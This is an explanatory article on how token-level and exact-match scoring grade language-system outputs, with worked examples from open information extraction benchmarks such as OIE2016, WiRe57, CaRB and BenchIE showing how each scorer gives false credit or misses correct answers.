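# Token-Level and Exact-Match Scoring: How the Choice Changes Benchmark Rankings

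## What do token-level and exact-match scoring measure?

Token-level scoring and exact-match scoring are two rules for grading a language system's written output against a reference answer. Token-level scoring gives credit in proportion to how many words the output and the reference share. Exact-match scoring gives credit only when the two are identical, usually ignoring trivial differences such as capitalization. Researchers use both rules to compare systems, and switching from one rule to the other can change which system ranks higher.

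A benchmark is a standard test that researchers run on many systems to compare the results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability of interest. One of its examples is GSM8K, where the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. A gold answer is a reference answer that the benchmark treats as correct. The scorer is the rule for turning outputs and gold answers into a number, along with the program that applies it.

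Exact match is much more common than token-level scoring. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact match and 40.7% used nothing else. Metrics that give partial credit, which include token-level scoring, appeared in 20.9%, and fewer than 1% relied on them alone. Part of exact match's share must come from multiple-choice tests, where comparing one letter with another is simple.

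### Why free-form answers need a matching rule

Scoring becomes difficult when a system writes its own answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formally define grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has one member, comparing the response's text with that answer is enough. But most questions have many correct answers, because people can phrase the same point in more ways than anyone can list.

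Multiple choice avoids this problem by listing the options and making exactly one of them correct. However, choosing an answer is a different task from producing one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options alone, without the questions, and it still chose correctly 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark where random guessing among ten options would score 10%.

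An ideal scorer for free-form answers would recognize when two sentences mean the same thing. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) calls this the "Key Problem" of the field, because the best automatic tools for judging this are the models being tested. Token-level scoring and exact match avoid the problem by comparing strings, using similarity of wording as a proxy for similarity of meaning.

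### One answer, three grades

A token is a word or punctuation mark as the scorer counts it. Token-level scoring rests on three quantities:

- precision = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the output
- recall = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the gold answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the output that is right, and recall is the share of the gold answer that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. An output with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55. A system therefore gains little by answering with one safe word.

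*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a benchmark of about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, reported both exact match and token-level F1. The F1 score treats each answer as a bag of tokens, so word order does not count. Before applying either metric, the scorer normalizes the answers by removing differences that should not matter, here punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Rajpurkar and colleagues also collected at least two extra answers for each test question, and the scorer uses whichever gold answer best matches the output.

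One pair of answers they mention is "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the longer phrase is the only gold answer and a system writes "the monsoon trough". Normalization removes "the" from both, leaving two tokens in the output and four in the gold answer. The strings still differ, so exact match gives 0. Token-level precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.67. If the shorter phrase is also listed as a gold answer, exact match gives full credit. Without normalization, it gives 0 again because the output contains an extra "the".

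Normalization can change an exact-match score even when the system's answer stays the same. It removes only the differences its designers anticipated. In tests for *Quasar* (2017), a pair of question-answering datasets, human testers lost credit for typing "0" where the gold answer was "zero". The word "exact" is a little misleading, because what counts as a match depends on the normalization. NVIDIA's *Scoring*, the documentation for a current evaluation toolkit, defines its exact-match function as a "normalized string comparison".

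### Open information extraction

Short answers are the easy case. A harder one is open information extraction, the task of turning a sentence into short statements of who did what, without a fixed list of relations to look for. Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *BenchIE*, introduce it with the sentence "Sen. Mitchell, who is from Maine, is a lawyer." From this a system should produce two statements:

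- ("Sen. Mitchell"; "is from"; "Maine")
- ("Sen. Mitchell"; "is"; "a lawyer")

Each extraction is a triple, with slots for a subject, a relation and an object. Traditional information extraction searches for relations from a list, such as *is the capital of*. As Fader, Soderland and Etzioni (2011) explain in *Identifying Relations for Open Information Extraction*, open information extraction needs no vocabulary chosen beforehand, so people can run it over huge collections of text on any subject. They use the triples to fill knowledge graphs (databases of things and the links between them), answer questions and summarize documents.

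The same freedom means that no triple has a single right wording. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Neural Open Information Extraction* that an extraction is valid as long as it is comprehensible and consistent with the text, and that different annotators may expect different facts. Their example is the pair (Einstein; was born in; Ulm) and (Ulm; is the birthplace of; Einstein), which state the same fact but differ in every slot. Good wording also depends on how the triple will be used. Gashteovski and colleagues note that a summarizer may join the slots back together, so it hardly matters whether a preposition ends the relation or begins the object. Someone building a knowledge graph, however, needs the object slot to hold only "Maine". Zhou and colleagues write that benchmarks for this task have typically used partial matching because the wording is so open.

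The systems are either rule-based or neural. Rule-based extractors such as ReVerb, ClausIE and MinIE analyze the grammar of a sentence and apply hand-written rules to it. MinIE (Gashteovski, Gemulla and del Corro, 2017), designed for compact output, also cuts details that it classes as overly specific. Neural extractors learn from examples, often the output of older extractors. OpenIE6 and M2OIE (*Multi²OIE*; Ro, Lee and Kang, 2020) label the words of the sentence as parts of a subject, relation or object, while IMoJIE writes its triples one word at a time.

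These designs affect the wording of what a system extracts. *IMoJIE* (Kolluru, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) points out that a system that only labels words cannot extract ("Trump"; "is the President of"; "US") from the phrase "US President Trump", because the phrase doesn't contain "is" or "of". *OpenIE6* (Kolluru, Adlakha and colleagues, 2020) gets around this by adding the words "is", "of" and "from" to every input sentence. Any scorer that is sensitive to wording will be affected by such differences, regardless of the facts expressed.

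### Four choices inside a scorer

A scorer for triples involves at least four decisions, which are easy to confuse because "token-level against exact match" sounds like only one. *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (Chen, Gantt and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to separate them. In its framework, a scorer measures the similarity of each output to each gold answer, pairs outputs with gold answers under some constraint, and converts the pairs' total similarity into precision, recall or F1.

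Start with the unit that earns credit. Suppose a system reads the Mitchell sentence and returns ("Sen. Mitchell"; "is"; "from Maine"), with "from" in the object slot instead of the relation. Set against the gold triple ("Sen. Mitchell"; "is from"; "Maine"), this one output can earn almost anything:

| Unit | Comparison with the gold triple | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Token, anywhere in the triple | 5 of 5 tokens shared | 1.00 |
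| Token, in the correct slot | 4 of 5 tokens shared | 0.80 |
| Slot | 1 of 3 slots identical | 0.33 |
| Whole triple | not identical | 0.00 |
| Fact, if the gold list includes both placements of "from" | identical to a listed wording | 1.00 |

Experts disagree about which of these grades is fair. Gashteovski and colleagues accept some prepositions in either slot. In *BenchIE^FL*, a revision of the same benchmark, Lamarche and Langlais (2024) reject a match if a preposition has been moved out of the relation, arguing that this can change the relation's meaning.

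Strictness, or how alike two units must be to earn credit, is separate from the choice of unit. Chen and colleagues write exact matching of a triple as a multiplication. Each slot scores 1 if it is identical to the gold slot and 0 if it is not, and the scorer multiplies the three numbers, so a single wrong slot gives the whole triple a 0. Token overlap replaces the 1s and 0s with graded scores. SciREX, a benchmark for extracting results from machine-learning papers, gives a phrase full credit if its overlap with the gold phrase (the shared tokens divided by all the tokens in either phrase) exceeds one half. This rule is all-or-nothing, but the phrases need not match exactly.

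Scores also depend on alignment, the rule that pairs outputs with gold answers. A one-to-one rule lets each output count toward at most one gold answer, while a many-to-one rule lets several gold answers share an output. Suppose a system returns only one long triple, ("Sen. Mitchell"; "is"; "a lawyer from Maine"). When tokens are matched slot by slot, it covers all five tokens of the gold triple about the lawyer and four of the five in the gold triple about Maine. Its recall is 0.90 under many-to-one alignment. Under one-to-one alignment, it is paired with the lawyer triple and the Maine triple counts as missed, so its recall is 0.50. Some scorers use both rules. Kolluru, Adlakha and colleagues describe CaRB, a crowdsourced benchmark for this task, as using one-to-one alignment for precision and many-to-one for recall.

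The last step is averaging. Rajpurkar and colleagues compute F1 for each question and then average over the questions, so a one-word answer counts as much as a ten-word answer. A scorer could instead pool the tokens from all the answers. If a system finds the single token of one gold answer and three of the nine tokens of another, its average recall is 0.67, but its pooled recall is 0.40. The averaging method also affects scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Biderman and colleagues report that averaging by subject instead of by question moves MMLU scores by several percentage points.

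Switching from token-level scoring to exact match changes both the unit, from the token to the whole answer, and the strictness, from partial credit to all-or-nothing. Alignment and averaging could stay the same, but researchers who adopt a new benchmark often get a new alignment rule and new gold answers too. Lamarche and Langlais make this point about open information extraction, where benchmarks rank different systems first but also differ in their annotation principles, texts and matching rules. A fair test of the scoring rule has to keep everything else the same.

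### False credit and missed credit

A scorer can err by giving points to a wrong output (false credit) or by withholding points from a correct one (missed credit).

The Mitchell sentence can produce both false credit and missed credit. An extractor might well return ("Maine"; "is"; "a lawyer"), since "Maine" is the noun closest to "is a lawyer". This triple is nonsense, but it gets false credit under token-level scoring, with an F1 of 0.67, because three of its four tokens are in the correct slots of the five-token gold triple ("Sen. Mitchell"; "is"; "a lawyer"). Another extractor might return ("Mitchell"; "is"; "a lawyer"), which most readers would accept. Its token-level F1 is 0.89, but under exact match it scores 0 unless someone has listed the version without "Sen."

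On this pair, token-level scoring ranks the sensible triple above the nonsensical one, whereas exact match scores both at zero. But partial credit isn't necessarily safer, because both rules can credit wrong outputs and deny credit to correct ones. Gashteovski and colleagues argue that token overlap makes both errors. The triple ("Sen. Mitchell"; "works as"; "an attorney") means the same as the gold triple, but the two share only the subject, so its F1 is 0.36, well below the score for the claim that Maine is a lawyer. Exact match also credits a wrong output whenever the gold answers contain the same mistake.

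How much each error matters depends on how people plan to use the output. Chen and colleagues suggest that requiring exact matches may be appropriate where precision matters most, but less so where users would trade a little precision for better recall.

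## How does token-level scoring give credit to wrong answers?

A token-level scorer counts the words that an output shares with a gold answer, without checking whether they still state the same fact. An extraction can take most of its words from a true statement, assert something false, and still get most of the points. The exact number depends on the details of the scorer. In open information extraction, the OIE2016, WiRe57 and CaRB benchmarks each came with a scorer meant to fix faults in earlier ones, but all three scorers can still give credit for wrong triples.

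### Why these benchmarks give partial credit

Before 2016, developers of open information extraction systems mostly graded them by hand, labelling a sample of each system's triples as correct or incorrect. This gave them precision but not recall, because nobody had listed the triples the system should have found. The labels were also unreliable. In *WiRe57*, Léchelle, Gotti and Langlais (2018) compare two triples from an earlier evaluation, (his; has; coming trip) and (its; has; parent). Both turn a possessive into a statement of fact, but the annotator rejected the triple about the trip and accepted the one about the parent.

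With a fixed list of gold triples, a program can do the grading and measure recall as well. But most benchmarks list only one wording per fact, so where each slot begins and ends depends partly on the conventions chosen for the benchmark. In their annotation guidelines, Léchelle and colleagues prefer (Tokyo; is the capital of; Japan) to (Tokyo; is; the capital of Japan), because they consider richer relations more meaningful and easier to compare. That's a sensible preference, but the second triple states the same fact. If a system produced it, exact match would give it 0, while counting shared words slot by slot would give it an F1 of 0.50, because "Tokyo", "is" and "Japan" are in the expected slots and "the capital of" is not.

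Experts would do badly under exact match too. Two experts annotated the same texts for WiRe57, settled their disagreements, rewrote their guidelines and then annotated a few new sentences. A little more than half of their new extractions matched exactly, and the rest missed a few details. If one expert's extractions had been scored against the other's, nearly half would have failed exact match.

Automatic extractors produced exact matches far less often. Léchelle and colleagues ran seven of them on their benchmark and paired 625 extractions with a gold triple, requiring at least one shared word in each of the subject, relation and object. Only 62 of the 625 were identical to the gold triple. Part of the gap comes from words that the annotators had added to make a fact explicit, which an exact match also had to include. Even so, exact-match scoring would have rejected about nine in ten of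 these pairs, many of which differ from the gold triple in only a few words.

Partial credit avoids penalizing correct extractions that differ from the gold wording, which is a good reason to use it as long as the gold list has one wording per fact. Gashteovski and colleagues, who criticize token-level scoring, also say that benchmark designers adopted it for this reason. They propose listing every accepted wording of a fact, in what they call a fact synset, and then requiring an exact match.

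### OIE2016: enough shared words make a match

*Creating a Large Benchmark for Open Information Extraction* (Stanovsky and Dagan, 2016) introduced the first large benchmark for the task. The benchmark, which other researchers call OIE2016, has 10,359 gold extractions for 3,200 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Wikipedia. Stanovsky and Dagan generated the extractions automatically from an older dataset in which people had answered questions such as "Who left something?" about the verbs in each sentence.

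Stanovsky and Dagan's original scorer matched an extraction to a gold triple if the two had the same grammatical head in every slot. The head of a phrase is the word that the others depend on, such as "votes" in "sufficient votes". They chose this rule so that a system wouldn't lose a point for leaving out a preposition or an auxiliary verb. One of them wrote out triples by hand for 100 sentences, and the automatic gold list scored an F1 of 95.8 against those triples under this rule.

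The code that they released later uses a different rule, which compares all the words in a triple. It works roughly like this:

1. The scorer joins the slots of each triple into a single string of words.
2. It goes through the gold triples in arbitrary order and looks for an extraction that shares enough words with each one. Once it finds a match, neither triple can match anything else.
3. Precision is the number of matched extractions divided by all extractions. Recall is the number of matched gold triples divided by all gold triples.

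The evaluation uses shared words to decide whether there is a match, but it gives every match a full point. In a note accompanying the code, Stanovsky and Dagan say that they made the evaluation slightly more lenient after publication, and that this changed the scores of the systems they had tested but not how the systems compared with one another.

According to Léchelle and colleagues, more than half of the words in an extraction must appear in the gold triple for the two to match. *CaRB* (Bhardwaj, Aggarwal and Mausam, 2019) describes the rule in much the same way. Taken literally, this rule would reject most extractions that are more than twice as long as the gold triple, yet both groups found that the code doesn't penalize length. The code more likely measures how much of the gold triple the extraction covers.

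Because the scorer joins the slots together, the score doesn't reflect who did what. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of "I ate an apple", where the scrambled triple (ate; an apple; I) earns perfect precision and recall. They also found that the scorer compares every word with every other word, so several copies of a word in the extraction can all match one copy in the gold triple. A system could therefore return (ate; ate; ate) for the same sentence and get three matches out of a possible four.

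The scoring rule also seems to have affected how good the gold list looked. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote their own expert triples for 50 of the sentences and scored OIE2016's gold list against them. Its F1 was 0.60 when they counted tokens and 0.57 under a word-matching rule, far below the 95.8 out of 100 it scored in the other test. They suspect the gap arose because that test used head matching, which they consider much laxer. They may be right, but the two tests also used different experts and sentences.

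### WiRe57: counting words slot by slot

Léchelle and colleagues wrote 343 gold triples by hand for 57 sentences. Their scorer gives credit for individual words in the correct slot instead of requiring an exact match. Some of the facts have more than three slots, but they are scored the same way.

Let *s* be the number of words that an extraction and a gold triple share when the scorer compares subject with subject, relation with relation and object with object. For each pair:

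- precision = *s* ÷ words in the extraction
- recall = *s* ÷ words in the gold triple

A pair is eligible only if *s* includes at least one word from each of the three main slots. The scorer takes the eligible pair with the highest F1, removes both triples from the pool, and repeats until no eligible pairs are left. This method is greedy, meaning that it always takes the best pair available without checking whether another arrangement would give a better total. The result is a one-to-one alignment. The scorer then computes the system's overall scores from the pairs it has chosen:

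- system precision = sum of *s* over all chosen pairs ÷ words in all the system's extractions
- system recall = sum of *s* over all chosen pairs ÷ words in all the gold triples

Unmatched extractions add nothing to the sum, but their words still count in the total for precision. This penalizes long extractions, which OIE2016 did not do. A scrambled triple such as (ate; an apple; I) also fails, because it shares no word with the gold triple in any slot.

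WiRe57's scorer can give credit to some false triples because it compares only the subject and object when the annotators had to supply the whole relation themselves, as in (Paris; is in; France) from the phrase "Paris, France". Léchelle and colleagues did this to avoid penalizing systems for failing to guess words that aren't in the sentence. A system could therefore return (Paris; is; France) and score as well as it would with the correct triple.

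### CaRB: one alignment for precision, another for recall

Bhardwaj and colleagues had trained crowd workers write new gold triples for 1,282 of the OIE2016 sentences. Their scorer also compares words slot by slot, but it uses a different alignment and a looser condition for pairing, which requires only one shared word in the relation.

CaRB builds a table with a row for each gold triple and a column for each extraction. Each cell holds the precision and recall of that pair. To get overall recall, the scorer takes the highest recall in each row and averages these over the gold triples. One extraction can be the best match for several rows. To get overall precision, the scorer matches extractions to gold triples one-to-one, from the best match to the worst, and averages the precision over all extractions, counting unmatched ones as 0.

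The example that Bhardwaj and colleagues use to explain this is "I ate an apple and an orange." There are two gold triples, (I; ate; an apple) and (I; ate; an orange). One system returns a single unsplit triple, (I; ate; an apple and an orange), and another returns only (I; ate; an apple). The cells for the two systems are:

| Gold triple | Unsplit triple | Apple triple only |
|---|---|---|
| (I; ate; an apple) | precision 4/7, recall 4/4 | precision 4/4, recall 4/4 |
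| (I; ate; an orange) | precision 4/7, recall 4/4 | precision 3/4, recall 3/4 |

Four of the unsplit triple's seven words match whichever gold triple the scorer pairs it with, so its precision is 4/7, or 0.57. It contains every word of both gold triples, so its recall is 1. The apple triple has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.875, the average of 1 and 0.75.

Bhardwaj and colleagues chose this alignment deliberately, because they thought a system that packs two facts into one triple should get some credit for finding both. OIE2016 gives both systems a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, although the unsplit triple contains strictly more information. But their alignment also gives the other system, which never mentions an orange, 75% of the available recall for the fact that the speaker ate one, because it matches the words "I", "ate" and "an".

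Here is how all three scorers treat these outputs and two worse ones, with precision first and recall second:

| Output | OIE2016 | WiRe57 | CaRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| (I; ate; an apple and an orange) | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.50 | 0.57, 1.00 |
| (I; ate; an apple) | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.875 |
| (I; ate; an apple), returned twice | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.875, 0.875 | 0.875, 0.875 |
| (ate; an apple; I) | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

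Gashteovski and colleagues write that existing scorers reward a system for extracting the same fact several times, while Bhardwaj and colleagues write that CaRB penalizes redundant extractions because its alignment for precision is one-to-one. The row with the repeated triple shows that both are partly right for this example sentence. Returning the apple triple twice raises F1 from 0.67 to 1.00 under OIE2016 and to 0.875 under WiRe57, since the extra copy gets paired with the gold triple about the orange. Under CaRB, F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.875. The penalty is small because the extra copy still gets a precision of 0.75 for a fact it doesn't state.

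CaRB's looser condition for pairing can also give credit to wrong triples. Lamarche and Langlais list the triples that several extractors produced from a sentence about John Crozier Jr., who began building a flying machine in the 1890s but died in a feud. One triple from the rule-based extractor ReVerb was (the 1890s; was killed in; a feud). If the gold triple were (John Crozier; was killed in; a feud), WiRe57 would not pair the two, because their subjects have no word in common. CaRB would pair them, match five of the seven words in each, and give ReVerb's wrong triple an F1 of 0.71.

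### When the wrong answer scores higher

So far the wrong answers have mostly earned less than the right ones. Gashteovski and colleagues found a case in CaRB where this isn't so. The sentence says that Sen. Mitchell "is confident he has sufficient votes", which he would use "to block such a measure with procedural actions." There is one gold triple for it, which covers the whole sentence:

- subject: "Sen. Mitchell" (2 tokens)
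- relation: "is confident he has" (4 tokens)
- object: everything from "sufficient" to "actions" (10 tokens)

Most people would accept a shorter object, "sufficient votes", as a correct extraction. An extractor that picks the wrong noun might return "sufficient actions" instead, which is false, because what the senator has is votes. The table gives the CaRB scores for several objects, assuming that the subject and relation are correct:

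| Object | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sufficient votes" | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "sufficient" | no | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| "sufficient actions" | no | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "sufficient procedural actions" | no | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| "sufficient actions to block such a measure with procedural votes" | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correct answer and the wrong answer "sufficient actions" each match 8 of the 16 gold tokens, so they tie. Adding "procedural" to the wrong answer raises its count to 9, so it scores higher than the correct one. All three extractions have perfect precision because every word in them appears somewhere in the corresponding slot of the gold triple.

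The last row is an invented case that swaps "votes" and "actions" in the full object. It earns a perfect score because the scorer ignores word order within each slot. An extractor that copies words from the sentence in order is unlikely to make this mistake, but a system that writes its own wording might.

The head matching in the original OIE2016 paper would judge the short answers correctly here, because the head of the gold object is "votes". The rule in the later code could do worse than CaRB. If it requires an extraction to cover more than half of the gold triple, "sufficient votes" fails because it covers exactly half, while "sufficient procedural actions" passes.

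Dropping a small word can be a worse error than picking the wrong noun. In another CaRB sentence, a state containing only zeros can not occur. OIE2016's gold list had this as (the state containing only zeros; occur), which means the opposite. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite this as an error in the older benchmark, and their own gold triple restores "can not". Yet if a system returned the old version, CaRB would give it a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86, because all six of its tokens are among the eight gold tokens.

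Examples like these show that false credit is possible, but not how often real systems receive it. They also show that it isn't limited to answers that are nearly right, such as a name with a missing initial. A token-level scorer gives "not" and "votes" the same weight as "a", so a single wrong word lowers the score by the same amount whether it preserves the meaning or reverses it.

### Two programs built to expose the scorers

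Another way to test a scorer is to give it output that is bad by design. Léchelle and colleagues wrote a 25-line program called Munchkin, which makes no attempt to understand a sentence. It takes the first word as the subject, the next word as the relation and everything else as the object. Then it moves the boundary along by one word and returns the sentence again, and so on. For "I ate an apple and an orange" it would produce five triples:

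- (I; ate; an apple and an orange)
- (I; ate an; apple and an orange)
- (I; ate an apple; and an orange)
- (I; ate an apple and; an orange)
- (I; ate an apple and an; orange)

Munchkin gives each successive triple a lower confidence. OIE2016 ranks extractions by confidence and measures precision and recall at different cut-offs. At the cut-off that keeps only the top two triples for this sentence, each gold triple is paired with an extraction that contains all of its words, so precision and recall are both 1.

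On the full benchmark, Munchkin scored well above the genuine systems. Léchelle and colleagues tested it with the released code, which uses a word-matching rule. They believed the head-matching rule in the original paper had similar problems, but they didn't report testing it.

WiRe57's scorer rewards this trick much less, because it ignores confidence and counts every word a system returns. Munchkin's five triples for the apple sentence contain 35 words, and 8 of them earn credit. Munchkin's recall is still 1, but its precision is only 0.23.

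Gashteovski and colleagues ran a similar test on CaRB. Their naive baseline makes each verb in the sentence a relation, with everything before the verb as the subject and everything after it as the object. If it treats "is", "has" and "block" as the verbs in the Mitchell sentence, it returns three triples, including ("Sen. Mitchell is confident he"; "has"; "sufficient votes …"). The subject is a fragment of a clause, so the triple would be useless in a knowledge graph. But 13 of its 16 tokens match the gold triple, which also has 16 tokens, so its F1 is 0.81, higher than the 0.67 for the correct short answer.

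For the sentence as a whole, the baseline would get a recall of 0.81. Its precision would be 0.27, because only one of the three triples can be paired with the single gold triple. The results that Gashteovski and colleagues report for the 300 sentences they tested are similar:

| Naive baseline | CaRB | BenchIE |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

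Gashteovski and colleagues' own benchmark, BenchIE, requires an exact match with one of the listed wordings of a fact. Under CaRB, the baseline had higher recall than all six real systems tested. Part of the gap between the columns comes from differences between the two benchmarks' gold answers. But the baseline's output was almost certainly poor. When Gashteovski and colleagues compared its triples with the closest gold triples slot by slot, most had only the relation right or nothing right.

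The naive baseline distorted CaRB's rankings less than Munchkin distorted OIE2016's. Munchkin beat the real systems overall, whereas the baseline beat them only on recall, and its low precision kept its F1 below that of all but one of them. CaRB's F1 still greatly overstated the baseline's quality, ranking it above a published system.

### The pull toward long extractions

Both programs gain credit from long extractions. Under CaRB, adding words to an extraction can raise its recall but never lower it, and one long extraction can be the best match for every gold triple in the sentence. Only precision penalizes the extra words, and the penalty can be small. An extractor that copies whole clauses loses precision only for words that the gold triple doesn't contain, and some of CaRB's gold triples are as long as the sentence.

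This matters more because extractors write triples of different lengths. Lamarche and Langlais found that extractions averaged 7.5 words for ReVerb and 7.9 for MinIE, both rule-based, and 12.2 for OpenIE6 and 13.4 for IMoJIE, both neural. For the sentence about John Crozier Jr., IMoJIE returned a triple with a 23-word object that covered everything from his being a pioneer to his death in the feud. MinIE split the same material into short triples, but it also wrongly extracted (he; complete; it), about a machine that Crozier never finished. Gashteovski and colleagues argue that the difference in length helps explain why neural systems get much higher recall under CaRB.

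*DiffIE* (2026), which introduces a new extractor, notes that CaRB's standard matching favors overly long extractions. It still reports standard CaRB scores, but treats BenchIE and a version of CaRB that uses one-to-one alignment throughout as the more rigorous tests.

Some designers have added a length penalty to token-level scoring. *EAGER* (2026) trains language models to extract events from text, rewarding each phrase for its overlap with the gold phrase, calculated as in SciREX, minus a penalty if the phrase is too long. That should deter a model from copying whole clauses the way Munchkin does. In the Mitchell sentence, though, the wrong answer would still score higher, because neither answer is long enough to be penalized. "Sufficient procedural actions", which is wrong, has an overlap of 0.30 with the ten-word gold object, while "sufficient votes" has 0.20.

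A tighter limit on the allowed differences would help more. *R1-RE* (2025), which trains language models to extract relations, argues that exact matching can be too rigid for such models. Its scorer accepts a name or phrase that differs from the gold answer by one token at the beginning or end. This rule would accept "Mitchell" for "Sen. Mitchell" and reject every short object in the Mitchell table, including the correct one. It would also accept "president" where the gold answer is "former president".

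## How does exact matching reject right answers, and what would prevent it?

Exact matching gives no credit to a false triple that borrows most of its words from a true one. It also gives no credit to a true triple that differs from the gold answer by a single word. The first sentence in BenchIE's gold file is about a man who "served as the first Prime Minister of Australia" and later "became a founding justice of the High Court of Australia". Suppose a benchmark lists only one wording of the first fact, (He; served as; the first Prime Minister of Australia). Four possible outputs would score as follows:

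| Output | Correct? | Exact match | Token-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (He; served as; first Prime Minister of Australia) | yes | 0 | 0.94 |
| (He; served; as the first Prime Minister of Australia) | yes | 0 | 0.89 |
| (He; served as; the first Prime Minister) | yes | 0 | 0.88 |
| (He; served as; the High Court of Australia) | no | 0 | 0.71 |

Exact match gives the three correct triples the same score as the nonsensical one. Normalization that removes articles would make the output that lacks "the" match, but it wouldn't help with a preposition in the wrong slot or a shorter object.

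Names cause the same trouble in question answering. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) describes a system that answered "Tim Cook" when asked who runs Apple. The gold answer was "Timothy Donald Cook", so exact match marked the answer wrong, just as it would have marked "Tim Apple". The paper also cites a 2020 competition in which human judges reviewed answers that had failed to match and rated nearly a third of them definitely or possibly correct.

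Language models that extract data from product pages often write more than the gold answer contains. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *Beyond Exact Match*, give the example of "Fiji Natural Artesian Water" where the gold answer is "Fiji". When they tested two models, 23.2% of the outputs that failed exact match passed a looser string comparison. They count all of these as correct, but no person checked them. The looser comparison gives full marks whenever one string contains the other, so it would accept "off-white" for "white". It would also reject "navy" for "dark blue", so the true share of failed outputs that were correct could be higher or lower than 23.2%.

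### Listing every accepted wording

One remedy is to keep exact matching but list more gold answers. When the answer is a name, a program can find many of the alternatives. Si and colleagues took alternative names from Freebase, a large knowledge base, and from Wikipedia, and added them to the gold answers of three question-answering benchmarks. This raised the average number of gold answers per question from 1–2 to 5–14, depending on the benchmark. A system's exact-match score rose by 0.7 points on SQuAD, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 4.8 on TriviaQA, where 93% of answers are named entities.

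Adding gold answers never lowers a score, even when the added answers are wrong. Si and colleagues note that a list of every possible string would give any system a perfect score, so they checked 150 answers whose scoring had changed from wrong to right, and judged 145 of them correct. But some of the alternative names were bad. For example, "France" was listed as another name for "Paris", which is wrong when the question asks for a city in France.

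There is no catalogue of alternative wordings for triples, so Gashteovski and colleagues had people write by hand BenchIE's lists of accepted wordings, called fact synsets.

The annotators could mark words as optional, so they didn't have to type out every wording. The synset for the man's service as prime minister has two entries, one with "as" in the relation and one with "as" in the object. In both entries, "the", "first" and "of Australia" are optional. Each optional part doubles the number of wordings, so each entry covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 wordings and the synset covers 16. These include all three correct triples in the table above but not the nonsensical one.

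The full sentence has five synsets:

| Fact | One accepted wording | Number of wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (He; served as; the first Prime Minister) | 16 |
| 2 | (He; served as Prime Minister of; Australia) | 8 |
| 3 | (He; became; a founding justice) | 20 |
| 4 | (He; became a justice of; the High Court) | 32 |
| 5 | (He; became a justice of the High Court of; Australia) | 16 |

Two experts built synsets for 300 of CaRB's sentences, working separately in three rounds:

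1. Each expert wrote down every triple in which a verb phrase connected two things, and grouped together the triples that stated the same fact.
2. They went through CaRB's gold triples for the same sentences and added any correct ones that they had missed.
3. They compared their synsets with the output of the extractors they were going to test. If an extraction matched nothing but was an acceptable wording of a listed fact, they added it to that synset.

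This took each expert about 80 hours, or 16 minutes per sentence, and they then settled their disagreements by discussion. They ended up with 136,357 wordings in 1,350 synsets, or about 100 wordings per fact. CaRB has 783 gold triples for the same 300 sentences.

Gashteovski and colleagues measured agreement as the share of each expert's facts that the other's triples covered, averaged over the two experts, and got 0.79. With one wording per fact, WiRe57's experts matched each other only a little more than half the time. The two studies used different sentences and guidelines, but the comparison suggests that fact synsets recover much of the missed credit. An expert scored against the other's list would still have missed about a fifth of the facts.

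Two features of this process limit what the lists contain. Annotators fill each slot by clicking on words in the sentence, using a tool described in *AnnIE* (Friedrich, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2021). That suits older extractors, which mostly copy words from the sentence. A language model might write (He; was; Australia's first prime minister), which is correct but would match nothing because "was" isn't in the sentence. The third round also made the lists more complete for the extractors that the experts checked than for later ones.

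### How BenchIE counts

BenchIE's score uses the ordinary formulas for precision and recall, but with unusual definitions of what to count:

- A true positive (TP) is a fact that at least one extraction matches.
- A false positive (FP) is an extraction that matches no wording of any fact.
- A false negative (FN) is a fact that no extraction matches.
- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

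Suppose an extractor returns four triples for the sentence about the prime minister:

- (He; served as; the first Prime Minister), which matches fact 1
- (He; served; as first Prime Minister), which also matches fact 1
- (He; became; a founding justice), which matches fact 3
- (He; served as; the High Court of Australia), which matches nothing

The extractor found two of the five facts and made one error, so its precision is 2/3 (0.67), its recall is 2/5 (0.40), and its F1 is 0.50. The second version of fact 1 does not change these numbers, but under OIE2016's scorer, repeating a triple could raise the score.

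Repeated errors do lower BenchIE's precision, because it counts true positives by fact and false positives by extraction. If the extractor also returned (He; served; as the High Court of Australia), it would be repeating its mistake in different words. Three of its five triples (0.60) would be correct, but they state only two facts, so BenchIE would give it a precision of 2/4, or 0.50. BenchIE's precision can therefore differ from the share of extractions that are correct. An extractor that returns several versions of everything will get a lower precision than an equally accurate one that returns a single version. ClausIE sometimes does this. For the sentence about John Crozier Jr., it stated twice that a pioneer "was killed" in a feud, once with an extra clause at the end.

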